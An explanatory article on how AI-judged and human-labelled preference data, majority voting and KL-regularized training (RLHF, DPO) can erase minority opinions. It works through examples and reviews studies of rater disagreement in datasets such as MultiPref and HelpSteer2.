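# AI-Judged Preference Data and the Spread of Human Opinion

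## How preference data is made and what it can record about disagreement

Preference data consists of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a label marking the preferred response. Developers use it late in the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model first learns to predict text from a huge body of documents, then learns to imitate sample answers (supervised fine-tuning). After that, it learns from preference pairs which of its possible answers to favour. People once supplied all the labels, but now they often come from an AI judge, a language model that compares or scores responses in place of a person.

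People disagree about which of two responses is better, and sometimes they consider them equally good. The preference distribution of a pair is the share of a population that prefers the first response, the share that prefers the second, and the share that calls a tie. One label from one judge cannot record all three shares. How much of this information is lost, and whether AI judges lose more of it than human judges do, depends on how developers collect, store and use the labels.

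Developers use comparison labels because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert, in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the labels a "proxy signal" and explains that they work because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. A label only ranks one response against another, so a pair yields a chosen response and a rejected one even if both are wrong or both are excellent.

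### From prompts to labelled pairs

To make preference data, developers first gather prompts from conversations, public collections of instructions, or models that write new ones. A person who labels a live conversation usually writes the prompts too, whereas an AI judge works from a list. Models then write the responses, whether a person or an AI will label them. Lambert recommends sampling responses from the model being trained or a closely related one, because models tend to respond differently and a model learns less from comparisons between another model's answers.

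A person usually sees two responses side by side and picks one, so the pair exists before the label. An AI judge can do the same, but in many recipes it scores each response, and a script then forms pairs from the scores. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of open Japanese and English models, documents one such recipe in full. The developers sampled four responses to each prompt from their own model, and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored them for helpfulness from 1 to 10. The top response became the chosen one and the bottom response the rejected one. This is best-of-n pair construction with a small n. In this method, developers sample n responses, score them, and pair the top one with a low one.

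The answer format limits what a human label can record. On a typical five-point scale, a rater can mark A as much better, A as better, a tie, B as better, or B as much better. Some early projects used eight-point scales. An even number of points leaves no middle option, so a rater who sees no difference has to pick a side.

AI judges can give a probability for each response instead of picking a winner. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, asked a model which of two responses was preferable and used the probabilities it gave to the answers "1" and "2" as a soft label, such as 0.6 for one response and 0.4 for the other. Because the order of the responses can affect a model's choice, they ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

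A soft label of 0.6 is one model's probability for one symbol, and whether it matches the share of human raters who prefer that response is an empirical question. Averaging over the two presentation orders can also produce a label near 0.5 through position bias alone. If a judge gives 0.9 to whichever response it sees first, the average is exactly 0.5 whatever the two responses contain.

Developers then aggregate the judgements. When several people have labelled a pair, developers can reduce their votes to the most common verdict, called the majority label, so a six-to-four vote looks the same as a ten-to-nil one. Even a single rater's answer tends to lose its grades. Lambert notes that projects that used the eight-point scale still reduced it to a binary signal before training. With an AI judge, aggregation often means averaging over criteria. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues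 (2023) had GPT-4 grade responses separately for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and averaged the grades into one score. A truthful but unhelpful response can then get the same score as a helpful but unreliable one, which hides a trade-off that two readers might disagree about.

Some pipelines also filter out pairs on which the judge saw little difference. The LLM-jp-4 developers kept a helpfulness pair only if its top score was above 6 and at least two points higher than the bottom score. *FinTrace* (2026), a study of AI agents that use financial tools, allowed its judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to answer "tie", then discarded the ties and every comparison that the reference solution lost. Pairs on which people would disagree can still pass such filters when the judge's scores are far apart.

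Human data is filtered in similar ways. When Lee and colleagues measured how often their AI judge agreed with people about summaries, they kept only the comparisons in which the human annotator was highly confident. This is a sensible way to test whether a judge can spot a clear winner, but it leaves contested cases untested.

### From labels to a trained model

One way to train on the pairs goes through a reward model, a model that learns from preference data to give each response a score. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry formula, in which r is the score:

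$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \text{logistic}(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives about 73%, and a gap of three gives about 95%. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. With soft labels, the best fit is a specific gap, which is about 0.41 for a label of 0.6. Lee and colleagues trained their reward model on soft labels. The language model then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

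Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and penalizes the model for departing from a reference model, usually a copy of itself from before preference training. In effect the score in the Bradley-Terry formula becomes a measure of how far the model has moved towards a response:

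$$P(\text{chosen over rejected}) = \text{logistic}\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{chosen})} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected})}\right)$$

π is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, π_ref is the reference model's probability for it, and β sets how strongly the model is kept close to the reference. The LLM-jp-4 developers set β at 0.5. Training pushes the left-hand side up for every pair in the data. In their standard forms, neither DPO nor the reward model has an input for who supplied a label or how many others would have preferred the other response.

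In a third arrangement, the AI judge scores each new response during reinforcement learning, so no stored pairs are needed. Lee and colleagues also tried this. Their reward was the average of the scores from 1 to 10, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, so a judge that split its probability evenly between 2 and 10 produced the same reward as one that put it all on 6. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a more recent setup of this kind, with gpt-oss-120b as the judge at temperature 0, which turns off random sampling. The 30,823 prompts came from two collections of human preferences, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, but the training did not use the human labels.

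### How AI judges came into use

Until late 2022, training of this sort meant reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), typically with tens of thousands of human labels. In *Constitutional AI*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced some of the human labels with a model's judgments. They showed the model two responses to a harmful prompt and asked which was better according to a written principle, drawn from a list of roughly ten. The model's answers became the labels for harmlessness, while people still provided the labels for helpfulness. They trained one preference model on both. The paper also named the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

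Part of the argument for the change was that anyone can read ten principles and see what values they express, which is impossible with tens of thousands of labels. But such a short list also concentrates the choice of values in whoever writes it. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that they had picked their principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research, and thought a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them.

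Unlike that experiment, work by Lee and colleagues that first appeared in 2023 compared human and AI labels directly. Human evaluators preferred the AI-feedback model to the starting model 71% of the time on summaries, against 73% for the human-feedback model. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%, and neither difference was statistically significant. The AI-feedback model did better on harmlessness, with 88% of its responses rated harmless, against 76% for the human-feedback model.

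UltraFeedback, also from 2023, brought AI judging to developers outside the large companies. Cui and colleagues collected 63,967 prompts, drew four responses to each from a pool of 17 models, and had GPT-4 grade every response. This produced about 340,000 pairs, compared with about 118,000 in the largest human-labelled set they considered. Lambert says in *Lecture 7* of a course based on the textbook that the dataset "kickstarted the DPO revolution". He estimates that a human preference label costs between one and ten dollars or more, while one from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent.

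It is hard to quantify how common AI judging is in 2025 and 2026. Lambert's lecture says that AI feedback became the default after some early debate, but that the leading companies still use human preference data and treat it as a competitive advantage. The exact mix behind their latest models is unknown. Published recipes suggest that AI judging is routine. All of the roughly 150,000 pairs behind each LLM-jp-4 model came from a single AI judge. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture, in which an in-house reward model scored the writing pairs and people built and annotated the instruction-following pairs.

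Lambert reports a rule of thumb from early debates that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. The rule is useful for someone who wants a stable training signal, but applying it to disagreement requires care, because "noise" here includes both labels from raters who misread the question and labels that reflect a minority view.

### Three situations behind one even split

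Suppose ten people compare responses A and B on a form with two buttons, and each response gets five votes. At least three different situations could have produced this split.

Ten raters may split evenly because they are indifferent, as when the two responses are near-copies of one recipe. The question may instead be indeterminate. For example, the prompt might ask for an explanation of inflation, with A taking two sentences and B two pages, and the instructions might ask for the "more helpful" response. Every rater can see that A is more helpful to someone in a hurry and B to someone who wants to understand, but must still choose one. Or the raters may be opposed. If the responses take different sides on assisted dying, five raters may firmly prefer A and the other five just as firmly prefer B.

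| Situation | Two buttons | Two buttons and "tie" | Raters tick every verdict they find defensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | 5 for A, 5 for B | 10 ties | 10 tick only "tie" |
| Indeterminacy | 5 for A, 5 for B | Depends on how the instructions define a tie | 10 tick both "A" and "B" |
| Opposition | 5 for A, 5 for B | 5 for A, 5 for B | 5 tick only "A", 5 tick only "B" |

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where one rater considers more than one rating reasonable. This happens either because the item lacks context or because the instructions leave a term like "helpful" or "toxic" vague. It is different from disagreement between raters. The paper contrasts forced choice, where the rater must select one option, with a response set, where the rater selects every option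 that could reasonably apply.

A researcher can provably recover raters' response sets, meaning the options each rater finds reasonable, from forced-choice votes only if the task tells raters what to do when several options seem reasonable. Otherwise, infinitely many underlying patterns fit the same votes. For example, suppose a share t of raters find both verdicts defensible and choose by coin toss, while the rest divide evenly between firm supporters of A and of B. On average, A then receives (1 − t)/2 of the votes from its supporters and t/2 from the coin tosses, which add up to one half for every value of t. The researcher therefore can't tell from A's share of the vote whether none of the raters or all of them find both verdicts defensible.

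In the published version of their study, Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as toxicity and factual consistency. They found that checking AI judges against forced-choice human ratings could lead to choosing a judge up to 31% worse than the one their own method would pick. They had no real response sets from the human raters, so they simulated a range of them. The 31% is therefore best read as what can go wrong under plausible assumptions.

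Their remedies include a clearly defined tie option. This separates indifference from opposition as long as the answers aren't averaged afterwards. If five raters choose 1 and five choose 5 on the five-point scale, the mean is 3, which is the code for a tie. The option separates indifference from indeterminacy only if the instructions tell raters to record the two differently. With a bare "tie" button, each rater has to guess whether it covers both. Opposition matters most for minority views, and the working term for it in the data is a "diverging pair", meaning a pair on which human raters prefer opposite responses and at least one rater has more than a slight preference.

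The best-known result in favour of AI feedback is ambiguous in the same way. When Lee and colleagues compared the two trained models, evaluators ranked responses without ties, and the AI-feedback model won 50% of the comparisons on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue. The win rates alone don't show whether people found the two models equally good or whether some people reliably preferred one and some the other.

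### The pair, the group and the output

If an AI judge did report five to five on a pair that really divides people five to five, the stored label would match the overall preference distribution. It could still fail to capture the opinions of identifiable groups, such as the residents of a country or the members of an age group. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size. In one group 80% prefer option A, and in the other 20% do. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second still predicts 50% overall, which matches the population exactly, but it is off by 60 percentage points for each group. A good overall match therefore does not show that a model represents the groups within a population fairly.

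The remaining level is the trained model's output diversity, meaning how much its responses to one prompt differ in wording, ideas or values. A model trained on a dataset that preserves every split and every group's position could still always give the more popular answer. Varied outputs don't necessarily express varied opinions, because a model can rephrase one opinion indefinitely. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish covering the range of views people hold from matching how often people hold them. The number of different answers a model generates doesn't establish either. Where a population largely agrees, a model that gives nearly the same answer every time may be reflecting it accurately.

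## Theory: what labelling and training do to a split vote

To train a model on a split vote, someone turns the votes into labels, and an optimiser then uses the labels to change the model's output probabilities. Either step can remove a minority's view, and a worked example shows how much each removes.

Suppose users ask a model for advice. An answer of kind A recommends one course of action, while an answer of kind B sets out the options and leaves the choice to the user. On every such prompt, 60% of the population prefer A and 40% prefer B. Before preference training, the model gives each kind of answer half the time. Its developers collect thousands of pairs with one answer of each kind, enough for a reward model to learn a general score for each.

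### Three ways to label the same population

Under the first rule, one randomly chosen person labels each pair. Each label picks either A or B, but 60% of them favour A, so the dataset as a whole still holds the preference distribution, although no single pair does. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) warn against reading one person's vote as a unanimous preference, and add that the vast majority of datasets either use one rater per pair or release only the aggregated result.

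Under the second rule, five people vote on each pair and the developers keep the majority label. A wins whenever it gets three, four or five votes:

$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 \approx 0.683$$

So 68.3% of the labels favour A. With 101 voters per pair, the figure would be about 98%. The more people the developers consult on each pair, the fewer labels reflect the minority's view.

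Under the third rule, an AI judge labels every pair and always picks A, so 100% of the labels favour A. Real judges vary more, so this is an extreme case. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) treats a judge as having its own preference probability for each pair, and counts any difference from the human probability as bias. By that definition, the bias here is 40 percentage points.

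Measuring how often a judge agrees with human labels is a common check, but it does not penalize this bias. The judge that always picks A agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. A judge that picked A at random 60% of the time would reproduce the split but agree with a random person only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A developer who selects judges by agreement alone would therefore choose the first judge, whose labels leave out the minority's preference.

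### What training adds

The standard training objective rewards high scores and charges the model for moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here y is an answer, and π and r have the same meaning as in the earlier formulas. The first term is the average score of the model's own answers. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over those same answers, of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they separate, and β sets the price of each unit. The best possible solution has a simple form:

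$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. It disappears from the ratio of A to B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the score gap that best fits the labels is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of labels favouring A. Substituting that gap gives a result that Chen and colleagues prove for both reward-model training and DPO:

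$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The reference model gives A and B equally often, so the first fraction on the right is 1. With individual labels, the odds in favour of A are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. At β = 1 the trained model has the same odds and gives A 60% of the time. At β = 0.1 its odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, and it gives A 98.3% of the time.

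| Labelling rule | Labels favouring A | Outputs of kind A, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random person per pair | 60% | 60% | 69.2% | 98.3% |
| Majority of five people | 68.3% | 68.3% | 82.2% | 99.95% |
| Judge that always picks A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives typical values of β as 0.01 to 0.1, and calculates that at β = 0.1 an 80/20 split becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%. The LLM-jp-4 developers' value of 0.5 exaggerates a split much less. At β = 0.01, a model trained on individual labels from the 60/40 population would give an answer of kind B about once in 4 × 10¹⁷ attempts.

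Both labelling and the training objective remove opinion, and the objective does so even when every label comes from a different person and nobody takes a majority vote. At β = 0.1, replacing individual human labels with the judge's raises A's share of the labels from 60% to 100%, but its share of the outputs only from 98.3% to 100%. The choice of labeller matters more at higher β, under a training method that keeps proportions, or if the judge sides with the minority. A judge that always picked B would remove the view of the 60%, which individual labels could not do in this example.

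Researchers disagree about which part of the objective causes the loss of diversity. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL term. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the maximization of average reward, which the KL term counteracts. ("Mode collapse" means that a model's outputs concentrate on one or a few kinds.) The example favours the second account. Without a KL term, the optimum is 100% A even for a 51/49 split, because any share given to B lowers the average score. In the example, adding the term at β = 0.1 raises B's share to 1.7%.

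The analysis by Slocum and colleagues is still useful, because it separates two functions of the KL term. One part rewards entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, and the other rewards answers that the reference model finds likely. A single β controls both. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives entropy its own weight, α, and in the two-answer case the optimum becomes

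$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\; p(y)^{1/\alpha}$$

where p(y) is the share of people who prefer y. At α = 1 with an even reference, the 60/40 population gets 60/40 outputs whatever the value of β.

The concentration comes from the objective, not from a failure of the optimiser. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that under weak regularization the target distribution itself tends to concentrate, and that reversing the direction of the KL divergence does not prevent this. A lemma in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, so does the optimum, which the paper counts as avoiding mode collapse. The two results do not conflict, because the lemma guarantees only that each probability is above zero, and a probability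 of one in 4 × 10¹⁷ would satisfy it.

### Preference collapse and preference matching

The calculation so far assumed, for convenience, that the reference model gives A and B equally often. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, work out what happens when it doesn't. Take β = 1, the value at which the output shares in the table matched the shares of people preferring each answer, and suppose the reference model gives A 99% of the time. The odds of A over B become 99 × 1.5, and B's share of the outputs falls to 0.7%, although 40% of people prefer it. If the reference model instead gives B 99% of the time, A's share falls to 1.5%, although 60% of people prefer it.

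Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which minority preferences virtually disappear from the outputs. This can happen even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. The main text of their paper attributes it to a lopsided reference model, and an appendix adds the effect of a small β.

To see how lopsided reference models are, they sampled two responses to each prompt and compared the probabilities the model gave them. For both Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, one response usually had almost all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. They suspect that length is the cause, since a text's probability is a product over its tokens (words or parts of words) and shrinks with each one. This is weaker evidence of lopsidedness between kinds of answer than between individual texts, because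 long answers can together make up a large share of the outputs even though each one is improbable.

Their remedy starts from the desired result. They ask which penalty would make the optimal model reproduce the reward model's own probabilities, so that π(y) is proportional to e^{r(y)}. The condition leads to a differential equation, and its only solution, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum, is −log π(y). Averaged over the model's outputs, this penalty is the entropy. The new objective is

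$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(y) - \log \pi(y)\right]$$

Under this "preference matching" objective, the three labelling rules give 60%, 68.3% and 100%. The objective corrects the training step but not the labelling step, so a model trained on the labels of the judge that always picks A would still always give A.

The theorem assumes that the model can represent any distribution over answers, that training finds the global optimum, and that preferences follow the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two answers. The first assumption also matters for the standard objective. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers the case where answers are either valid or invalid and the model can't represent the ideal spread over the valid ones. When β is small, even a slight gain in validity then outweighs any distance from the reference model,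 so the paper predicts that training will drift towards narrow policies.

Preference matching also had a practical problem, because the entropy term favours spreading probability over all possible responses, and meaningless strings vastly outnumber sensible answers. On OPT-1.3B, perplexity rose above 2,300, compared with about 7 for standard training; lower values generally indicate more natural text. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the matching rule only to responses to which the reference model assigns reasonably high probability. This version reduced the mismatch between the trained model's pairwise preferences and the reward model's by 29% on Llama-2-7B and 41% on OPT-1.3B. Models trained this way typically had lower entropy than those from standard training, so closer matching did not make outputs more varied.

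### More than two answers

When a population is divided between two kinds of answer, a single score ranks the more popular one higher. With three or more kinds, the ranking can be less obvious. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater was. The paper proves that a reward model trained on such data ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by the average share of voters who prefer it to an alternative.

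We can see the effect by adding a third kind of answer, C, which only tells the user to consult a professional. The 60% rank the answers A, B, C. The 40% dislike being told what to do and rank them B, C, A.

| | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to C by | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats each alternative head to head, but fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these shares gives B the highest score, about 0.31 above A. At β = 0.1 with an even reference, the trained model gives B about 95% of the time. Including C in the data reversed the outcome, even though nobody ranked C first or changed their mind about A and B.

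The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random from all possible answers, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Best-of-n pair construction breaks the second assumption because it selects which responses are compared.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are in this group and each loses one unit of benefit when the chatbot includes the information, while each of the other 20% gains ten. Including it raises the average benefit by 1.2 units, but users vote against it four to one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. The Borda ranking does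 match that ranking if the hidden differences between users act like random noise, independent and identically distributed across answers. In the grant example they don't, because income affects one answer far more than the other.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single reward model fits the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how much of the feedback each group supplies. Assuming bounded features and some regularity conditions, it derives a minimum loss for each group relative to a model trained for that group alone. This minimum grows with how distinctive the group's preferences are and with 1 − η, where η is the group's share of the feedback. If the 60% and the 40% are two separate groups, 1 − η is 0.4 for the majority and 0.6 for the minority, so both groups lose, and the minority has the larger minimum loss.

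A reward model can retain some trace of the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of scores for each response instead of one number. They used the HH-RLHF data, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version, the text explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness labels alone and 77% on the harmlessness labels alone, but only 53% when the two were combined. The drop reflected the conflict between the two sets of labels, even though the model had no information about which instruction produced each label. Labels from a consistent judge with one fixed ranking would not have contained this conflict.

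### When the minority is mistaken

So far, the 40% have been people with a different opinion. Suppose instead that A is a correct proof and B contains a subtle error that four in ten raters miss. The 60/40 split then reflects differences in the raters' attention, not their values. A single label is right 60% of the time, a majority of five is right 68.3% of the time, and the judge that always picks A is right every time. Everyone, including the 40%, would want an optimum that almost never produces B.

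Slocum and colleagues point out that a small β filters out random error much as a majority vote does, which is also why it harms a minority opinion. They found that quality fell when they moved too far towards proportional outputs, and suggest noisy labels as one reason. To support this, they cite a 37% disagreement rate between raters in HH-RLHF and earlier work that attributes much of this disagreement to chance.

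A majority label improves on a single vote only if one response really is better, raters are right more often than wrong, and their mistakes are largely independent. Shared biases easily break that independence. If most raters favor longer answers, a majority of five will choose a longer but worse answer more reliably than a single rater would. Five votes sampled from one AI judge share that judge's biases, so they are poor substitutes for votes from five people.

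Majority labels have drawbacks even when all disagreement is error. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) compares training on every rater's label with training on majority labels. In its model, all raters apply the same rule with random mistakes, which excludes differences of opinion. If the statistical model describes the raters correctly, training on every label gives accurate probabilities and improves faster as raters are added. Majority labels inflate the learned scores by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of raters. In the 60/40 example, going from one rater's label to the majority label of five raises the score gap from 0.41 to 0.77. Since the optimum depends on the score divided by β, this has the same effect as cutting β from 0.1 to about 0.053.

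Cheng and colleagues also give the best theoretical argument for majority labels. If the statistical model of the raters is wrong, adding raters still improves a classifier trained on majority labels, while the advantage of using every label can disappear. This robustness is valuable because developers rarely know how their raters make mistakes. But developers can keep the individual votes, which they couldn't recover from the majority, and still compute majority labels later.

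The votes alone may not show whether a minority is mistaken. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) acknowledges that, with three raters, a two-to-one split in its own hate-speech data could reflect a real difference in standards or one person misreading the post. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites language research that traces disagreement to ambiguity, interpretation and values as well as error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some raters answer without having a preference. If all the votes for B come from such raters, nobody thinks B is better, so a model that gives A 98.3% of the time loses variety without suppressing anyone's opinion.

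The case for majority labels is therefore strong for proofs, code and factual questions, and weak for contested advice or politics. Xiao and colleagues likewise want outputs to match the preference distribution only where a prompt has no single correct answer. Most preference datasets mix both kinds of prompt, and training applies the same β to every prompt.

### Why real models stop short of the optimum

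The percentages in the table describe where training would lead if it ran to completion with perfect information, and real models often end far from that point. Chen and colleagues measured how often a model gives the higher probability to the response most raters preferred. Four openly available preference-trained models did so on 40% to 54% of pairs. These rates were 19 to 59 percentage points below what perfect optimization would have achieved, which the researchers calculated from the raters' vote shares and the reference models' probabilities. DPO in particular rarely reversed the reference model's ranking of two responses.

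Limited data can make the learned score gap too small or too large. The gap shrinks if a reward model has too few pairs to learn what separates A from B and often fails to distinguish them. But with one label per pair, a model that memorizes its training set treats each vote as unanimous and becomes overconfident. Xiao and colleagues note that reward models typically overfit in this way, and that β then partly serves to recalibrate them. The table's figures hold only for scores on the scale that the Bradley-Terry formula implies.

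Developers also stop training early. If the judge always picks A, the ideal score gap is infinite and the fit keeps improving as the gap widens, so training has to be stopped at some point. Xia and colleagues warn that near-unanimous preferences can lead DPO to overfit the labels and ignore the KL term. Outputs can shift long before the model fits the labels well. At β = 0.1, a DPO model that has gone from giving A 50% of the time to 73% still assigns a probability of only 52.5% to the label "A is preferred".

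Early stopping reduces the bias, as Xiao and colleagues say, but cannot remove it, because the target is biased. With individual labels and β = 0.1, training moves the example model from 50% A toward 98.3%. The model passes through 60% on the way, but the developers cannot tell from the objective that they should stop there. If the reference model had started at 90% A, training would never have passed through 60%.

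## Disagreement and ties in existing datasets

A majority label, or a judge that always picks the same side, discards more opinions when people are often divided. Most preference datasets can't show how often people disagree, because they hold one vote per pair or only a combined result. For *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual votes behind two human-labelled datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and released them with the support of the datasets' creators.

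In MultiPref, four raters compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. They could call a tie or mark one response as slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. Its raters scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness instead of choosing between responses. Zhang and colleagues then derived preferences from the scores, treating a one-point difference as slight and anything larger as significant. The raters were a fairly narrow group. All were fluent in English, and HelpSteer2's roughly 1,000 raters all lived in the United States. MultiPref had 189 raters, and its creators recorded their education to separate experts from other crowd workers.

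### How often people disagree, and about what

Diverging pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. On 11% of MultiPref's pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2's, raters significantly preferred opposite responses. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

These rates depend partly on how many people rate each pair, because one dissenter can be enough to make a pair diverge. Suppose that on every pair 90% of people strongly preferred one response and 10% strongly preferred the other. Four randomly chosen raters would disagree on 34% of the pairs, and three raters on 27%. Many of the pairs in the 39% figure may therefore have only a small minority on one side, rather than an even split.

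To find out why raters disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories. Three of the researchers labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to check whether they applied the categories consistently, and reached a kappa of just under 0.6. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages below add up to more than 100.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
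|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Unclear task with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | The model's stated inability to do the task | 4% | 4% |
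| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, invented facts or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that over 75% of the disagreements reflect individual preferences or unclear prompts, and that treating dissent as noise is therefore a mistake. Their count weakens the argument that majority labels mostly correct mistaken raters, since errors in the responses played a part in at most a quarter of the diverging pairs. But they inferred the causes from the text rather than asking the raters. Two responses nearly always differ in length, so a disagreement caused by one careless rater could easily be classified under "length", and the true share of noise may be higher than the table shows.

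The categories also show what people disagree about in ordinary chat data. One HelpSteer2 prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response introduced itself as a robust and scalable server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited. Both are reasonable readings of the prompt, so this is a case of indeterminacy. A MultiPref prompt asked for acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically. One response rejected the idea and the other listed some methods, which is closer to a conflict of values. Such conflicts are a minority, and most disagreements concern length and layout. A dataset can only record moral disagreement if its prompts provoke it. HelpSteer2's sample had no safety disagreements, while MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

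### Reward models on divided pairs

In theory, a reward model trained on every vote should learn a small score gap where people are divided. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on each dataset, with one version using majority labels and another using all the individual votes. They then evaluated both versions on 500 unseen pairs per dataset.

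Using every vote made the models less confident in general, but no better at identifying which pairs divided people. On MultiPref, the average probability the model gave to its favoured response fell from 79% to 67% on pairs where raters agreed, and from 66% to 58% on pairs that most raters called a tie.

The researchers tested this with a measure called AUROC, treating a small score gap as a prediction of disagreement. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen pair with strong disagreement has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair with agreement, so guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, the Bradley-Terry models scored 0.458 with majority labels and 0.438 with all votes. On HelpSteer2, they scored 0.482 and 0.489, respectively. Two much larger public reward models also did no better than guessing on MultiPref. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model scored 0.494, and Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter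 Nemotron scored 0.400. Results below 0.5 mean the gap was, if anything, slightly larger on pairs that strongly divided people.

Zhang and colleagues say that reward models are about as decisive on diverging pairs as on agreed ones, but their averages support a slightly weaker claim in at least one case. For a model that predicted HelpSteer2's scores from combined labels, the average gap was 1.57 points on agreed pairs, 0.86 on ties and 1.22 on diverging pairs, about halfway between the other two. On the strongly diverging pairs it was 1.34.

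The Bradley-Terry formula can express a near-even split, so it does not force this result. But the model has to predict from the text alone that a new pair will divide people, and a few votes on each of several thousand pairs may be too little data to learn this. Even a model that learned it could not distinguish indifference from opposing preferences, because a score gap of zero fits both.

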